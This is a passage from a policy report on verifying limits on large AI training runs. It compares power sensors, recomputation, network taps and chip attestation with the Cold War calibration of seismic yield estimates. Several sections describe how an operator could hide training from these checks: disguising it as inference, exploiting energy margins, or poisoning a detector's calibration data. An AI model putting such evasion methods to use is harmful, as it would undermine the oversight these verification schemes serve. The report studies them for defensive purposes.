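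A compute threshold makes the inspectors' job easier because a forbidden run is large. It would occupy 69 percent of the chip-hours in the Texas building. If each record covers one chip-hour and the operator has disguised the run as customers' queries, three random checks have a 97 percent chance of finding it. If the operator spreads the run across a hundred such buildings, the share of false records falls to about 0.7 percent, and inspectors need around 430 checks for a 95 percent chance. Those checks still take very little computing compared with the run. Real checks would take more computing, because chips in a large training job constantly exchange data and inspectors may have to repeat the work of a whole group of chips.

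The formula assumes that a check always recognises a false record. If a check does so only half the time, 300 checks have a 78 percent chance of catching falsification when 1 percent of the records are false, instead of a 95 percent chance. The formula also assumes that the records cover all the work. An operator could commit to true records for every job in Texas while running forbidden training in a second, undeclared building. No number of random checks on the Texas records would reveal that training. Inspectors would need satellite images, chip tracking or an insider to find it.

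### When a repeated computation gives a different answer

Even when an operator is honest, rerunning its work may not give exactly the same result. AI chips round numbers during a calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, suppose a chip adds 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in a common 16-bit format. If it adds the two large numbers first, they cancel, and the total is 1. If it adds −65,504 and 1 first, the result rounds back to −65,504, and the total is 0.

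On a busy server, the order of arithmetic operations, which affects rounding, depends partly on how many other requests the machine is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave one model the same input 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and got 80 different outputs. A rerun that doesn't match the original record is therefore weak evidence of cheating, and a cheat could blame rounding for a real difference.

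Karvonen and colleagues address this by measuring the size of the disagreement. A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with some randomness. If the operator and the checker use the same starting number for their random choices, more than 98 percent of tokens match. Where they differ, the checker calculates how strongly its own copy of the model preferred another token. It averages these scores over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs. In tests, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish almost perfectly between the declared model and a cheaper version that stored each weight in only four bits. A second method, which compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal numbers, needed only two tokens to do the same. But these fingerprints show only that the model could have processed the text. An operator could write the text some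 other way and compute a matching fingerprint afterwards.

The comparison became less sensitive when honest operators used different chips. Allowing both Nvidia's A100 and H200 chips widened the range of scores from honest operators, and for one of the two models tested, the method had trouble detecting a small change in the randomness setting. This would matter for an agreement between the United States and China, whose data centres increasingly use different chips.

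In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) try to remove the disagreement altogether. They worked out how three generations of Nvidia chips round and order their sums, which can change the result. One short multiplication gives 0 on Nvidia's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100. They then wrote software that imitates the chips on an ordinary processor. In every test, it matched the original chip's result to the last bit, including when multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) with 4,096 rows and columns. The checker only needs to know which chip did the work. This is a substantial result because matrix multiplication is most of what a model does, but it covers only Nvidia chips, and someone would have to do the same for Chinese ones.

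When a training run is repeated, small differences can accumulate until the final weights differ noticeably from the original ones. This is a good reason to repeat short segments from saved weights, as *SciCheck* does, instead of a whole run.

In principle, a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof could replace recomputation and keep the operator's data secret, but it is too slow to be practical for now. One system that Karvonen and colleagues describe takes about 44 minutes to prove a single token of a small model's output.

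### Power sensors

Recomputation can confirm that declared work took place, but the chips may also have done undeclared work. A power meter might reveal this extra work because every operation uses energy, and inspectors can attach their own meter to the power supply without relying on the operator's software.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much work an operator could hide from a perfect meter that measures only total energy. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator declares 100 units of work and that honest work takes between 0.8 and 1.2 joules per unit. Inspectors then have to accept any reading up to 120 joules. If the operator does the declared work with 80 joules, it can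 spend the other 40 on hidden work unnoticed, which is enough for 80 units at 0.5 joules each.

In general, the energy available for hiding limits the secret work to

(highest honest cost − lowest honest cost) × declared operations ÷ lowest cost of a hidden operation,

plus an allowance for uncertainty about cooling and idle power. Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

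Using measurements on A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that in the worst case a meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because a chip works faster in simpler number formats. It is a cautious upper bound that real schedules may never reach, but one schedule they constructed hid at least 0.41 times the declared capacity. When they gave the inspectors the most additional information, including the ability to re-run the declared work under observed conditions, the bound fell to 0.059.

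The chips in Texas could do 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations in sixty days at peak performance. If the same fractions applied there, an operator could hide about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations when a meter was the only check, which is enough for a forbidden run. The additional information would reduce that to about 0.2 × 10²⁶, a fifth of the threshold.

Inspectors can learn more from a power meter if they track how its readings change over time. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Answering customers' queries produces no steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows the rhythm even as it drifts. With a meter that took two or more readings a second, the software found at least 96 percent of undisguised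 training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases.

The study also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step was effective, and its strongest form hid training from the software in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, though, the software caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small experiments, a model trained this way also needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to learn as much. An operator might accept the extra compute for an important run, but it would require many more chips or much more time, and either would leave further evidence. However, the power data came entirely from a simulation, and the software would also flag other work with a similar rhythm.

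Sensors on individual chips give a clearer signal. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of seventeen AI models and twenty-five other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights.

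Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, each of which slowed the training, by 28 to 69 percent. For three of the disguises, software that had learned from the others caught at least 99 percent of the training. The fourth disguise adjusted only a small set of added weights and hid the adjustments among ordinary queries. The software caught it 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model, and adding a rule that looked for the dip raised the figure to at least 98 percent. In an earlier study by Rahman and Tajdari, which used the chip's own internal readings, detection averaged 98.2 percent across twenty disguises but fell to 42.6 percent for a version of this fourth disguise. A worse weakness of internal readings is that the operator's software reports them and could replay old ones.

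All of this software had to learn what training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead taught a detector only what the declared work looks like, so that it would flag everything else. On a test day, he hid short bursts of training, from five seconds to four minutes long, among declared queries on one H200 GPU. The detector found all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

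That false-alarm rate mostly reflects idle time, since the chip was active for only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours. For actual queries, the data are consistent with anything up to 6.3 false alarms an hour. Even at one per 8.8 hours, the 70,000 chips in Texas would together produce nearly 8,000 false alarms an hour if each had its own detector. An alarm means only that a chip did something undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

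He also found a way to make the detector miss hidden training. Its alarm level is based on recordings of declared work running on the operator's own chips. When he added eighteen five-second segments of training, ninety seconds in total, to the 340 segments used to set the level, the detector no longer caught the best-hidden training. It raised no extra alarms, so inspectors would have had no warning. Testing it with undisguised training didn't expose the problem either, because it still caught more than 99 percent of that. To guard against this, inspectors would need to witness the original recordings and test the detector with training that closely resembles the declared work.

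### Network taps

Instruments could also be placed on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that would hash everything passing through them. Inspectors could later pick some of the hashes, and the operator would send the underlying data to a secure facility, which would repeat the computation to show whether the data came from declared work. The device would also rewrite unused parts of each message and even out the timing, since an operator could hide information in either.

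The device is meant to prevent the operator from secretly sending the results of a training run out through the cables. It isn't meant to stop a secret run inside the building. Guards would still have to look for hidden transmitters and people carrying drives, and the operator would have to store its traffic for as long as the agreement required. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. As of mid-2026 it was only a design, and it didn't address undeclared sites.

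A network can also limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to and from customers but not the much larger amounts of data needed to train across groups. In sixty days, 128 chips like those in Texas could do about 2.7 × 10²³ operations at 40 percent of peak, under 0.3 percent of the threshold. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to any code. This seems the most practical of the ideas for a building that is supposed to do only inference, though it would be useless for checking a permitted training run.

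### Signed statements from chips, and interviews with staff

The most detailed evidence would come from the chips. With attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software or work it is running, and inspectors check the signature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes an added processor in a tamper-proof case that could record how many operations a chip performed and which data it used, storing hashes in place of the data. A complete record of the chip's work might even show that certain operations did not take place, which satellites and power meters could not show.

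Some chips already have basic versions of these features, which cloud companies offer to customers who worry about theft. An agreement would need much stronger versions, because the chip's owner would have a reason to tamper with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of added processor in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Two years later, Kimpson and colleagues wrote in their paper on the limits of power draw that the tamper-resistant hardware and monitoring software for trustworthy internal readings "do not yet exist". Even if they did, the other government would still have to believe that the chip was what its maker claimed.

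Interviews need no new hardware. Inspectors can ask engineers what they ran last month, then compare the answers with each other and with the records. One person can write down a long list of invented computing jobs more easily than twenty people can remember it consistently. But a government could restrict knowledge of a secret run to a few people who lie well, and an honest engineer may be afraid to contradict the official account.

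### Six layers of evidence

Each method has a known weakness, so the natural response is to combine them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper hosted by the research organisation RAND, proposes six layers. It draws on existing research and eighteen expert interviews, and had not been formally peer reviewed. It covers activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The table's examples of how an operator might defeat each layer follow from the weaknesses described above.

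| Layer | What it supplies | How an operator might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed traces of what each chip ran | Extract the key or alter the chip |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, to compare with declared work | Send data around the tap |
| Power and other physical sensors | An estimate of total computing, to compare with re-run work | Make hidden work look like declared work |
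| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Tell only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Contradictions between people, or between people and records | Choose people who lie well |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages and human sources | Keep the project away from both |

Baker and colleagues say these layers must both confirm that declared work was what the operator said it was and rule out undeclared work, whether on known chips or at hidden sites. They treat satellite images and public documents as supplements because these are easier to evade.

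Using several layers of verification helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. If three methods each miss a forbidden run 30 percent of the time and their failures are independent, all three miss it only 2.7 percent of the time. If the same trick defeats all three, the figure stays at 30 percent, and the second and third methods add nothing. For example, a chip's signed statement and its internal power reading could both fail if the operator controls the chip, but a current clamp on the power cable would still work.

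The six layers are not fully independent. Whistleblowers, interviews and many intelligence sources all depend on people who know the secret, so a small and loyal team weakens all of them. Taps and sensors cover only the sites where someone has installed them, so detecting hidden sites depends mostly on chip tracking and human sources. Some methods also depend on others. Calculating hidden work from power use assumes that the declared work really happened, and only something like recomputation can show that. Together these two methods make one good layer, but if recomputation fails, the power reading also loses much of its value.

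Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. They expect that determined states could get around the technical layers until these have undergone substantial research, trial use and attempts to break them. The tests of 2025 and 2026 began that work, and the results on single chips are better than a sceptic would have predicted. But Baker and Kulp each co-wrote some of the later power studies, and both sets of H200 recordings came from equipment hosted by one company, Amodo Design. Nobody has yet published a test of these power sensors in a working data centre with an operator trying to cheat.

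## How Washington and Moscow came to agree on what a seismic reading meant

Even a perfect power sensor would give Washington and Beijing only a number, and they could disagree about what it meant. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed for thirty years about readings from seismographs, the instruments that record earthquakes. Seismographs thousands of kilometres away could pick up the tremor from an underground nuclear explosion, but analysts had to decide whether an explosion had caused it and, if so, how large the explosion was. For most of that time the two sides lacked calibration, an agreed relation between an instrument's reading and the quantity that the agreement limits. They finally got it by setting off two nuclear explosions and letting each other measure them at close range.

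### The experts of 1958

By 1958 public alarm about radioactive fallout had pushed both governments towards a ban on all nuclear tests. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that technical experts first study how to police one. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a ban was a political matter but then agreed, and the Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how the two governments saw the meeting's purpose differently. Moscow saw it as a formality on the way to a treaty and sent a senior diplomat along with its scientists. Washington wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible, and its State Department sent only three fairly junior observers.

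The experts agreed quickly that they could detect tests in the air and the sea. Underground tests were much harder to detect, because a deep explosion leaves no debris at the surface and only seismic waves reveal it. The experts also had very little data, because only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion had ever taken place, the American Rainier test of September 1957, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). Even the Americans had trouble agreeing on how far away Rainier had been detected. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that no instrument more than 400 kilometres away had detected it. After scientists protested, the commission changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a record from Alaska. But according to Richards and Zavales, that record showed numerous other signals of about the same strength in the same 24 hours.

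The experts accepted one way of telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every distant station should be upwards. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at least some stations should record a downward movement first. The American delegation wanted five stations to record the first movement clearly. It calculated that identifying 90 percent of events as strong as a one-kiloton explosion would take about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110, supplemented by existing earthquake observatories. The Western side refused to rely on observatories run by the country under suspicion, since a technician could make an upward movement look like a downward one by switching a few wires.

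Britain's Sir William Penney suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts, which would identify 90 percent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. The remaining 10 percent would need inspection. The Soviets estimated that there would be 20 such events a year, and the Americans estimated 100. Both delegations recommended this system but didn't settle whether an unidentified event would automatically lead to an inspection or the accused country could veto it.

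The CIA's Herbert Scoville recalled in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that the Americans generally argued from statistics and the Soviets from simplified theory. One Soviet Nobel laureate told the meeting that an experiment must be faulty because it conflicted with his theories. But in *Extract of a Letter from Dr. Scoville to Mr. Andry*, Scoville reported from Geneva "a real scientific difference of opinion" on seismology. He came away thinking that Moscow had no plans to test secretly, partly because it had pressed for a more sensitive network than the West wanted. That is reasonable evidence about Soviet intentions in 1958, but not about whether the network would work.

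### New data from Nevada

In October 1958 the United States carried out another test series, Hardtack II. Only two of its eight underground explosions, Logan (5 kilotons) and Blanca (19 kilotons), gave enough seismic data to judge the Geneva system. Their signals were only about 60 percent as strong as Rainier had led scientists to expect, and the first ground movement was harder to see. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* shows officials discussing the consequences in late December. Government seismologists had concluded, from data they called inadequate, that what the experts had said about 5-kiloton explosions actually applied to explosions of about 20 kilotons.

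A weaker signal matters because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. If a 5-kiloton explosion shakes the ground less than people thought, many more earthquakes each year resemble one. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that probably 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year could not be distinguished from 5-kiloton explosions, 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s it was clear that the figure for those two countries was about zero. Richards and Zavales trace the error to several estimates that were all wrong in the same direction. Romney counted about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, when there are about 7,500. He also underestimated the network's ability to detect small events, and he thought a given magnitude meant a larger explosion than it did.

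The American delegation gave the new data to the Soviets on 5 January 1959. The Soviets refused to consider it because the seismometers differed from those the experts had specified. That objection was weak, but they made better ones later that year. They pointed out that fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded the two explosions had settings accurate enough to measure magnitude. The two sides also disagreed about which stations to average. Between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from an explosion, a layer deep in the Earth spreads the waves out, and instruments record them faintly or not at all. The Americans included stations in this "shadow zone", which lowered the average magnitude and so raised the estimated number of earthquakes that resembled a bomb. The Soviets left those stations out, with the opposite result. Physics Today later described the experts on both sides as interpreting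 data "along national lines".

### The big hole

A second American finding was more damaging, because it concerned deliberate cheating. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that if a country set off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would flex and spring back instead of cracking, and the seismic signal could be up to 300 times weaker. Scientists call this decoupling. Latter and the physicist Hans Bethe presented the theory to the Soviet delegation in late 1959. Bethe recalled that the Soviets seemed stunned, because the theory implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a huge scale. They asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money finding ways around it.

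The theory was sound, but its practical importance was hard to judge. An American panel had already put the likely reduction in apparent yield at about tenfold. Chemical explosions in cavities in 1960 supported the principle but suggested a factor below 300. The State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group*, dated September 1959, warned that even several years' work might not settle whether anyone could dig a cavity suitable for decoupling. By December the physicist Harold Brown was much more confident. His *Telegram From Harold Brown to McCone* reported that a cavity big enough for 75 kilotons might take as little as two years and less than $20 million, with a crew of two for most of that time. Brown was urging his government to resume testing, so his account is partisan. He also wrote that Soviet scientists accepted the large decoupling factor in private but denied it in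 formal sessions.

At the same meetings, the two sides tried to agree on which tremors an inspector could investigate. Brown reported that under the American criteria, almost every event as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion would remain suspicious. The Soviet criteria would have classed every underground Hardtack explosion as an earthquake. The Soviets also wanted to exclude any event that the network couldn't locate to within 200 square kilometres, although Brown thought 2,000 was more realistic. An inspection might not settle the matter either. The Soviets maintained that drilling would always find radioactive debris, but Bethe calculated that drilling the whole area would take fifty thousand years.

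The scientists could not write a joint conclusion. They listed some improvements to the instruments that they agreed on and attached three statements, one from each country.

### A limit in the wrong unit

In February 1960 the United States proposed banning only underground tests that produced a seismic magnitude of 4.75 or more, to avoid the argument about small explosions. American experts thought this magnitude corresponded to an explosion of 19 or 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold in March, but it also wanted a moratorium on smaller tests and did not accept the American quota of inspections.

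Both sides were fortunate that they went no further, because magnitude 4.75 later turned out to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only about 2.5 kilotons at the site the Soviets later developed in Kazakhstan. Under the proposed treaty, the Soviet Union could have tested weapons with only a quarter of the yield allowed to the United States, even if both governments had obeyed the limit and agreed on every reading.

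On 3 March 1960 Soviet engineers exploded 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan, and the Americans heard that the seismic waves were as strong as those from a 5-kiloton explosion under Rainier conditions. The Soviets had not provided data that would have let the Americans check this calibration, and Latter refused to believe it without more details. Richards and Zavales now think the claim was about right, because seismic waves travel better through the rock in that region.

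### Three inspections or seven

The negotiators never agreed on what to do about tremors that remained unexplained. Moscow withdrew its acceptance of on-site inspection in November 1961 and by late 1962 was offering two or three inspections a year, by invitation. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, the American negotiator, Arthur Dean (1963), explained why Washington asked for more. It had wanted one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists thought there were at most 60 such events a year in their country, which would mean twelve inspections, and American scientists thought there were more, which could mean up to twenty. Better instruments had since let him come down to eight to ten. He also thought three inspections would in practice be one, because his government would never want to use its last and, after the first, would debate at length whether to use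 the second.

The two sides then disagreed about what they had said. A Soviet deputy foreign minister claimed that Dean had offered three inspections, which Dean flatly denied. President John Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that there appeared to have been "some misunderstanding". *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) reports that by early 1963 the Soviet figure was three and the American one seven, and argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt was tolerable.

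The treaty that the two countries and Britain signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades. Seismology meanwhile improved, largely with money that governments spent because of this dispute. By the late 1960s it had reached the standard Washington demanded in 1963, although nobody had built the network that the experts designed in Geneva.

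### How a tremor becomes a yield

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons. Seismologists could by then tell a large explosion from an earthquake without difficulty, so the two governments argued instead about how large an explosion had been.

Analysts start with the P wave, the fastest seismic wave and the first to reach a distant station. They measure how far it moves the ground (*A*, in nanometres) and how many seconds one cycle of the wave lasts (*T*). The magnitude is

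*m* = log(*A*/*T*) + *B*,

where the logarithm is to base 10 and *B* corrects for distance. An increase of one unit therefore means a wave ten times as large. Rock under a station can strengthen or weaken the wave, so analysts adjust for each station and average the results from many of them.

They then need a formula that connects magnitude to yield, which they can derive only from explosions whose yields they know. American scientists knew the yields of American tests and some French ones. The relation they published for Nevada in 1981, where *Y* is the yield in kilotons, was

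*m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*.

For the Balapan area of the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan, a relation published in 1992 was

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*.

Suppose that stations around the world record an explosion at Semipalatinsk and agree on a magnitude of 6.08. With the Nevada relation, log *Y* is (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81, or about 2.67, so the yield is 464 kilotons, about three times the limit. With the Semipalatinsk relation, the same magnitude gives a log *Y* of (6.08 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75, or about 2.17, so the yield is 149 kilotons, which is legal.

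The cause is geological. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) explains that the rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy, while the old, cold, solid rock beneath Semipalatinsk transmits the energy well. Evernden and Marsh (1987) made the same point about how the crust and upper mantle vary, during the continuing argument over Soviet compliance.

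American officials knew this, so they subtracted a correction from each Soviet magnitude before applying the Nevada formula. They increased the correction several times, as scientific panels recommended. The exact constants were classified. The dispute was about how large the correction should be, and the table shows why a few tenths mattered so much. It lists the yields obtained by subtracting different corrections from the magnitude of 6.08 and applying the published Nevada formula.

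| Correction | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 464 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 263 kilotons |
| 0.3 | 198 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 149 kilotons |

### A likely violation

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on scientific questions, examined the two arguments for this charge. The first was that several Soviet tests had considerably higher magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons. The second was that the largest explosions at Semipalatinsk had grown markedly about two years after the treaty was signed, which suggested that the Soviets had first tested up to the limit and then exceeded it.

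Seismologists outside the administration had a good answer to the first argument. They could estimate the correction without Soviet help by comparing P waves with surface waves, which mostly avoid the hot rock under Nevada. For explosions with equally strong surface waves, P-wave magnitudes were 0.3 to 0.4 lower in Nevada than at the Soviet sites. Lynn Sykes of Columbia University and his colleagues applied a correction of 0.35 to the six largest Semipalatinsk tests of 1976 to 1986. Using P waves alone, they estimated yields of 140 to 176 kilotons, with an average of 152.7. When they included the available surface-wave data, the highest estimate fell to 161 kilotons and the average to 149.7.

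A country that obeys a 150-kiloton limit can still produce a reading of 161 kilotons, because every measurement has some random error. If it repeatedly tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of its tests will seem slightly larger. With a smaller correction, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 appeared to exceed the limit, and analysts using the same method found that about as many American tests did too. This comparison is probably the most persuasive part of the defence, since anyone who accused Moscow of cheating based on such readings would have to accuse Washington too. Statisticians at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, also concluded that the overall pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

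The second argument depended on a guess about Soviet behaviour. Explosions at Semipalatinsk had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviets might have moved their larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic. Moscow had also agreed to let the Americans calibrate the site. Calibration would make the estimates of old tests more accurate too, so a government that had been cheating would have been helping the Americans detect it.

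The evidence for a correction of 0.35 was strong, but it was indirect and not quite proof, because no American had independently measured an explosion at Semipalatinsk. The treaty's protocol required each side to provide geological data and the yields of two calibration explosions for each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. The Senate withheld its consent, at least partly because it doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. Even after ratification, the Americans would have had to take the Soviet yields on trust.

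### Two explosions in 1988

In 1987 the two governments sent specialists from their nuclear weapons laboratories to Geneva to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. To resolve the dispute, the specialists proposed that each side measure an explosion at the other's test site and compare methods. Secretary of State George Shultz and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed the agreement for this Joint Verification Experiment in 1988. One explosion would take place in Nevada and the other at Semipalatinsk, each with a planned yield between 100 and 150 kilotons, close enough to the limit to be useful.

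The American instrument was called CORRTEX. Before a test, engineers drilled a second hole parallel to the one that held the bomb and lowered an electrical cable into it. When the bomb went off, the shock wave crushed and short-circuited the cable, starting near the explosion and moving outwards. Equipment at the surface recorded how quickly the cable shortened. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so analysts could calculate the yield if they knew the properties of the nearby rock. The hot or cold rock far below didn't affect the result, because the measurement was over before the waves had travelled that far. CORRTEX therefore gave seismologists a yield they had lacked, one that was independent of the seismic reading.

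CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons, according to its makers, so a reading of 150 kilotons would mean a true yield between about 115 and 195 kilotons 95 percent of the time. The official uncertainty for seismic estimates of Soviet tests was a factor of two, which would widen that range to between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that better seismic methods could already reduce the uncertainty to a factor of 1.5 or 1.6, and that calibration would bring it down to 1.3, the same as CORRTEX.

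This led to an argument about the experiment's purpose. The Reagan administration wanted to use CORRTEX at every Soviet test above 50 kilotons, with American staff and equipment on site each time. If the Office of Technology Assessment was right, the administration needed CORRTEX only once or twice. After that, distant seismographs would work as well without site visits, and would also work for smaller tests.

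The Nevada explosion, codenamed Kearsarge, took place on 17 August 1988. Scientists, technicians and observers from both countries were there "to measure yields of the explosions", according to a White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988). The weapons scientist Ryurik Trunin was on the Soviet team, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, which also has a photograph of specialists from both countries beside the container for the second bomb. The second explosion followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The White House announced the same day that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive, in another statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988). The White House can hardly have had time to analyse the second set of measurements, and its claim seems more like a negotiating position than a finding.

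The seismic result was more useful for settling the old accusation. The P waves from the Semipalatinsk explosion imply a yield of about 112 kilotons. For explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons, the difference between the two sites is about 0.35 magnitude units, the correction that Sykes and his colleagues had used. In 1989 Soviet scientists also published the yields of a number of earlier tests at Semipalatinsk. Ringdal (1989) compared those yields with recordings made at the time by NORSAR, a seismic observatory in Norway. Other countries still had to take the Soviet Union's word for the yields, but it would have found it hard to invent a whole series that fitted foreign recordings it didn't control.

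The governments signed a new verification protocol in June 1990. When one side planned a test above 50 kilotons, the other could measure the yield at the site by the shock-wave method and record the seismic waves at stations inside the testing country. For tests planned above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors to examine the site and the rock. The protocol gave Washington the on-site measurement it had wanted and the seismologists their calibrated stations. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, sixteen years after it was signed and two months after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test.

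The political will to settle the dispute existed before the experiment. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985 and wanted agreements, and a Soviet government that feared American visitors would never have allowed them near a bomb. But the Senate could not have learned how big the Soviet tests were from goodwill alone. The experiment gave officials who had made the accusation a reason to drop it without having to trust Moscow or admit that they had been wrong.

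### Rehearsing before there was a treaty

Other scientists had started work on a total ban long before governments were ready for one. The Group of Scientific Experts, formed in Geneva in 1976, brought together seismologists from many countries, including both superpowers. Although it had no treaty to verify, the group worked out how countries could exchange seismic data and tested this in large international exercises in 1984 and 1991 and a third that began in 1995. Participants exchanged mainly short summaries of each station's measurements in the first exercise and added recordings of the waves themselves in the second.

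These exercises dealt with problems that would otherwise have come up after signing, such as stations that reported late or in incompatible formats. They also gave the scientists practice at combining signals from different countries into a single list of events. This is difficult because about ten earthquakes a day are as strong as the Rainier explosion, and analysts have to work out which signals at different stations came from the same event.

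When negotiators completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, they could adopt a seismic network design that had already been tried. It has 50 main stations that send data continuously and 120 others that send it on request. The total of 170 matches the top of Penney's 1958 range. The treaty has still not entered into force, so the group's success was technical. The group's work also took two decades, which Daley considers much too slow for AI.

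### What a joint AI experiment would have to calibrate

The evidence on AI sensors is now roughly where seismology was in 1958. The experts designed a worldwide network largely from data on one explosion in Nevada, and data from the next two explosions contradicted their numbers. The power studies of 2025 and 2026 likewise rely on simulations and small numbers of American chips. The two governments need to take such readings on both countries' hardware before relying on them.

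A small experiment could start with a training job whose size both sides can calculate in advance. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of data, so a model with ten billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10²² operations. A thousand chips like those in the Texas building, running at 40 percent of peak, would finish in about 42 hours and use about 58 megawatt-hours. Engineers from both countries could watch the job run in an American data centre and then in a Chinese one, using the same meters in both.

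The two meters would probably give different readings for the same job. Suppose, with an invented figure, that the Chinese chips need twice as much energy for each operation, so the job uses 117 megawatt-hours there. Suppose also that an undeclared building in Guizhou draws 100 megawatts for sixty days. American analysts who applied the ratio from their own chips would calculate about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, above the threshold of 10²⁶. The Chinese ratio gives about 0.74 × 10²⁶, which is legal. The same problem arose at Semipalatinsk, and the joint run would solve it in the same way, by supplying a known quantity to compare with the reading.

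The experiment would also have to establish how often ordinary work sets off an alarm, and how far a repeated computation may differ from the original when one side uses Nvidia chips and the other uses Chinese ones. Both governments would need to see the raw recordings, because leaving out certain chips or hours could change the result, as the choice of which stations to average did in 1959.

A calibration of this kind would not last nearly as long as the one at Semipalatinsk. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a calibration holds only while the rock around the explosions stays the same, and rock changes over millions of years. A data centre can have new chips within two years and new software within a week. The two sides would have to repeat the experiment for each important type of chip, and probably after large changes in software.

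The operator can also change the reading on purpose. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a cheat can't exploit random error because nobody can predict which way it will go. A consistent error is dangerous if it is large enough, one side can exploit it, and the other side doesn't know about it. Soviet engineers couldn't heat the rock beneath Kazakhstan to weaken the waves, although setting off the explosion in a large cavity might have had a similar effect. An AI operator can lower the energy each operation needs, as Kimpson and colleagues showed. A joint run would therefore have to include attempts by one country's engineers to distort the reading and hide work from the other's.

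The analogy is weakest on what the agreement limits. The 1974 treaty limited yield, and a 150-kiloton explosion released as much energy in 1988 as it had in 1974. The same amount of compute, however, produces more capability as algorithms improve, so the meaning of a compute threshold changes. In the magnitude 6.08 example, the wrong formula exaggerated the yield by a factor of 3.1. Even the slowest rate of algorithmic improvement that Barnett cites would change the threshold's meaning by about the same factor every year. No joint experiment could fix the relation between compute and capability in advance, because that relation depends on methods nobody has invented yet.

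## How much certainty is enough, and how soon

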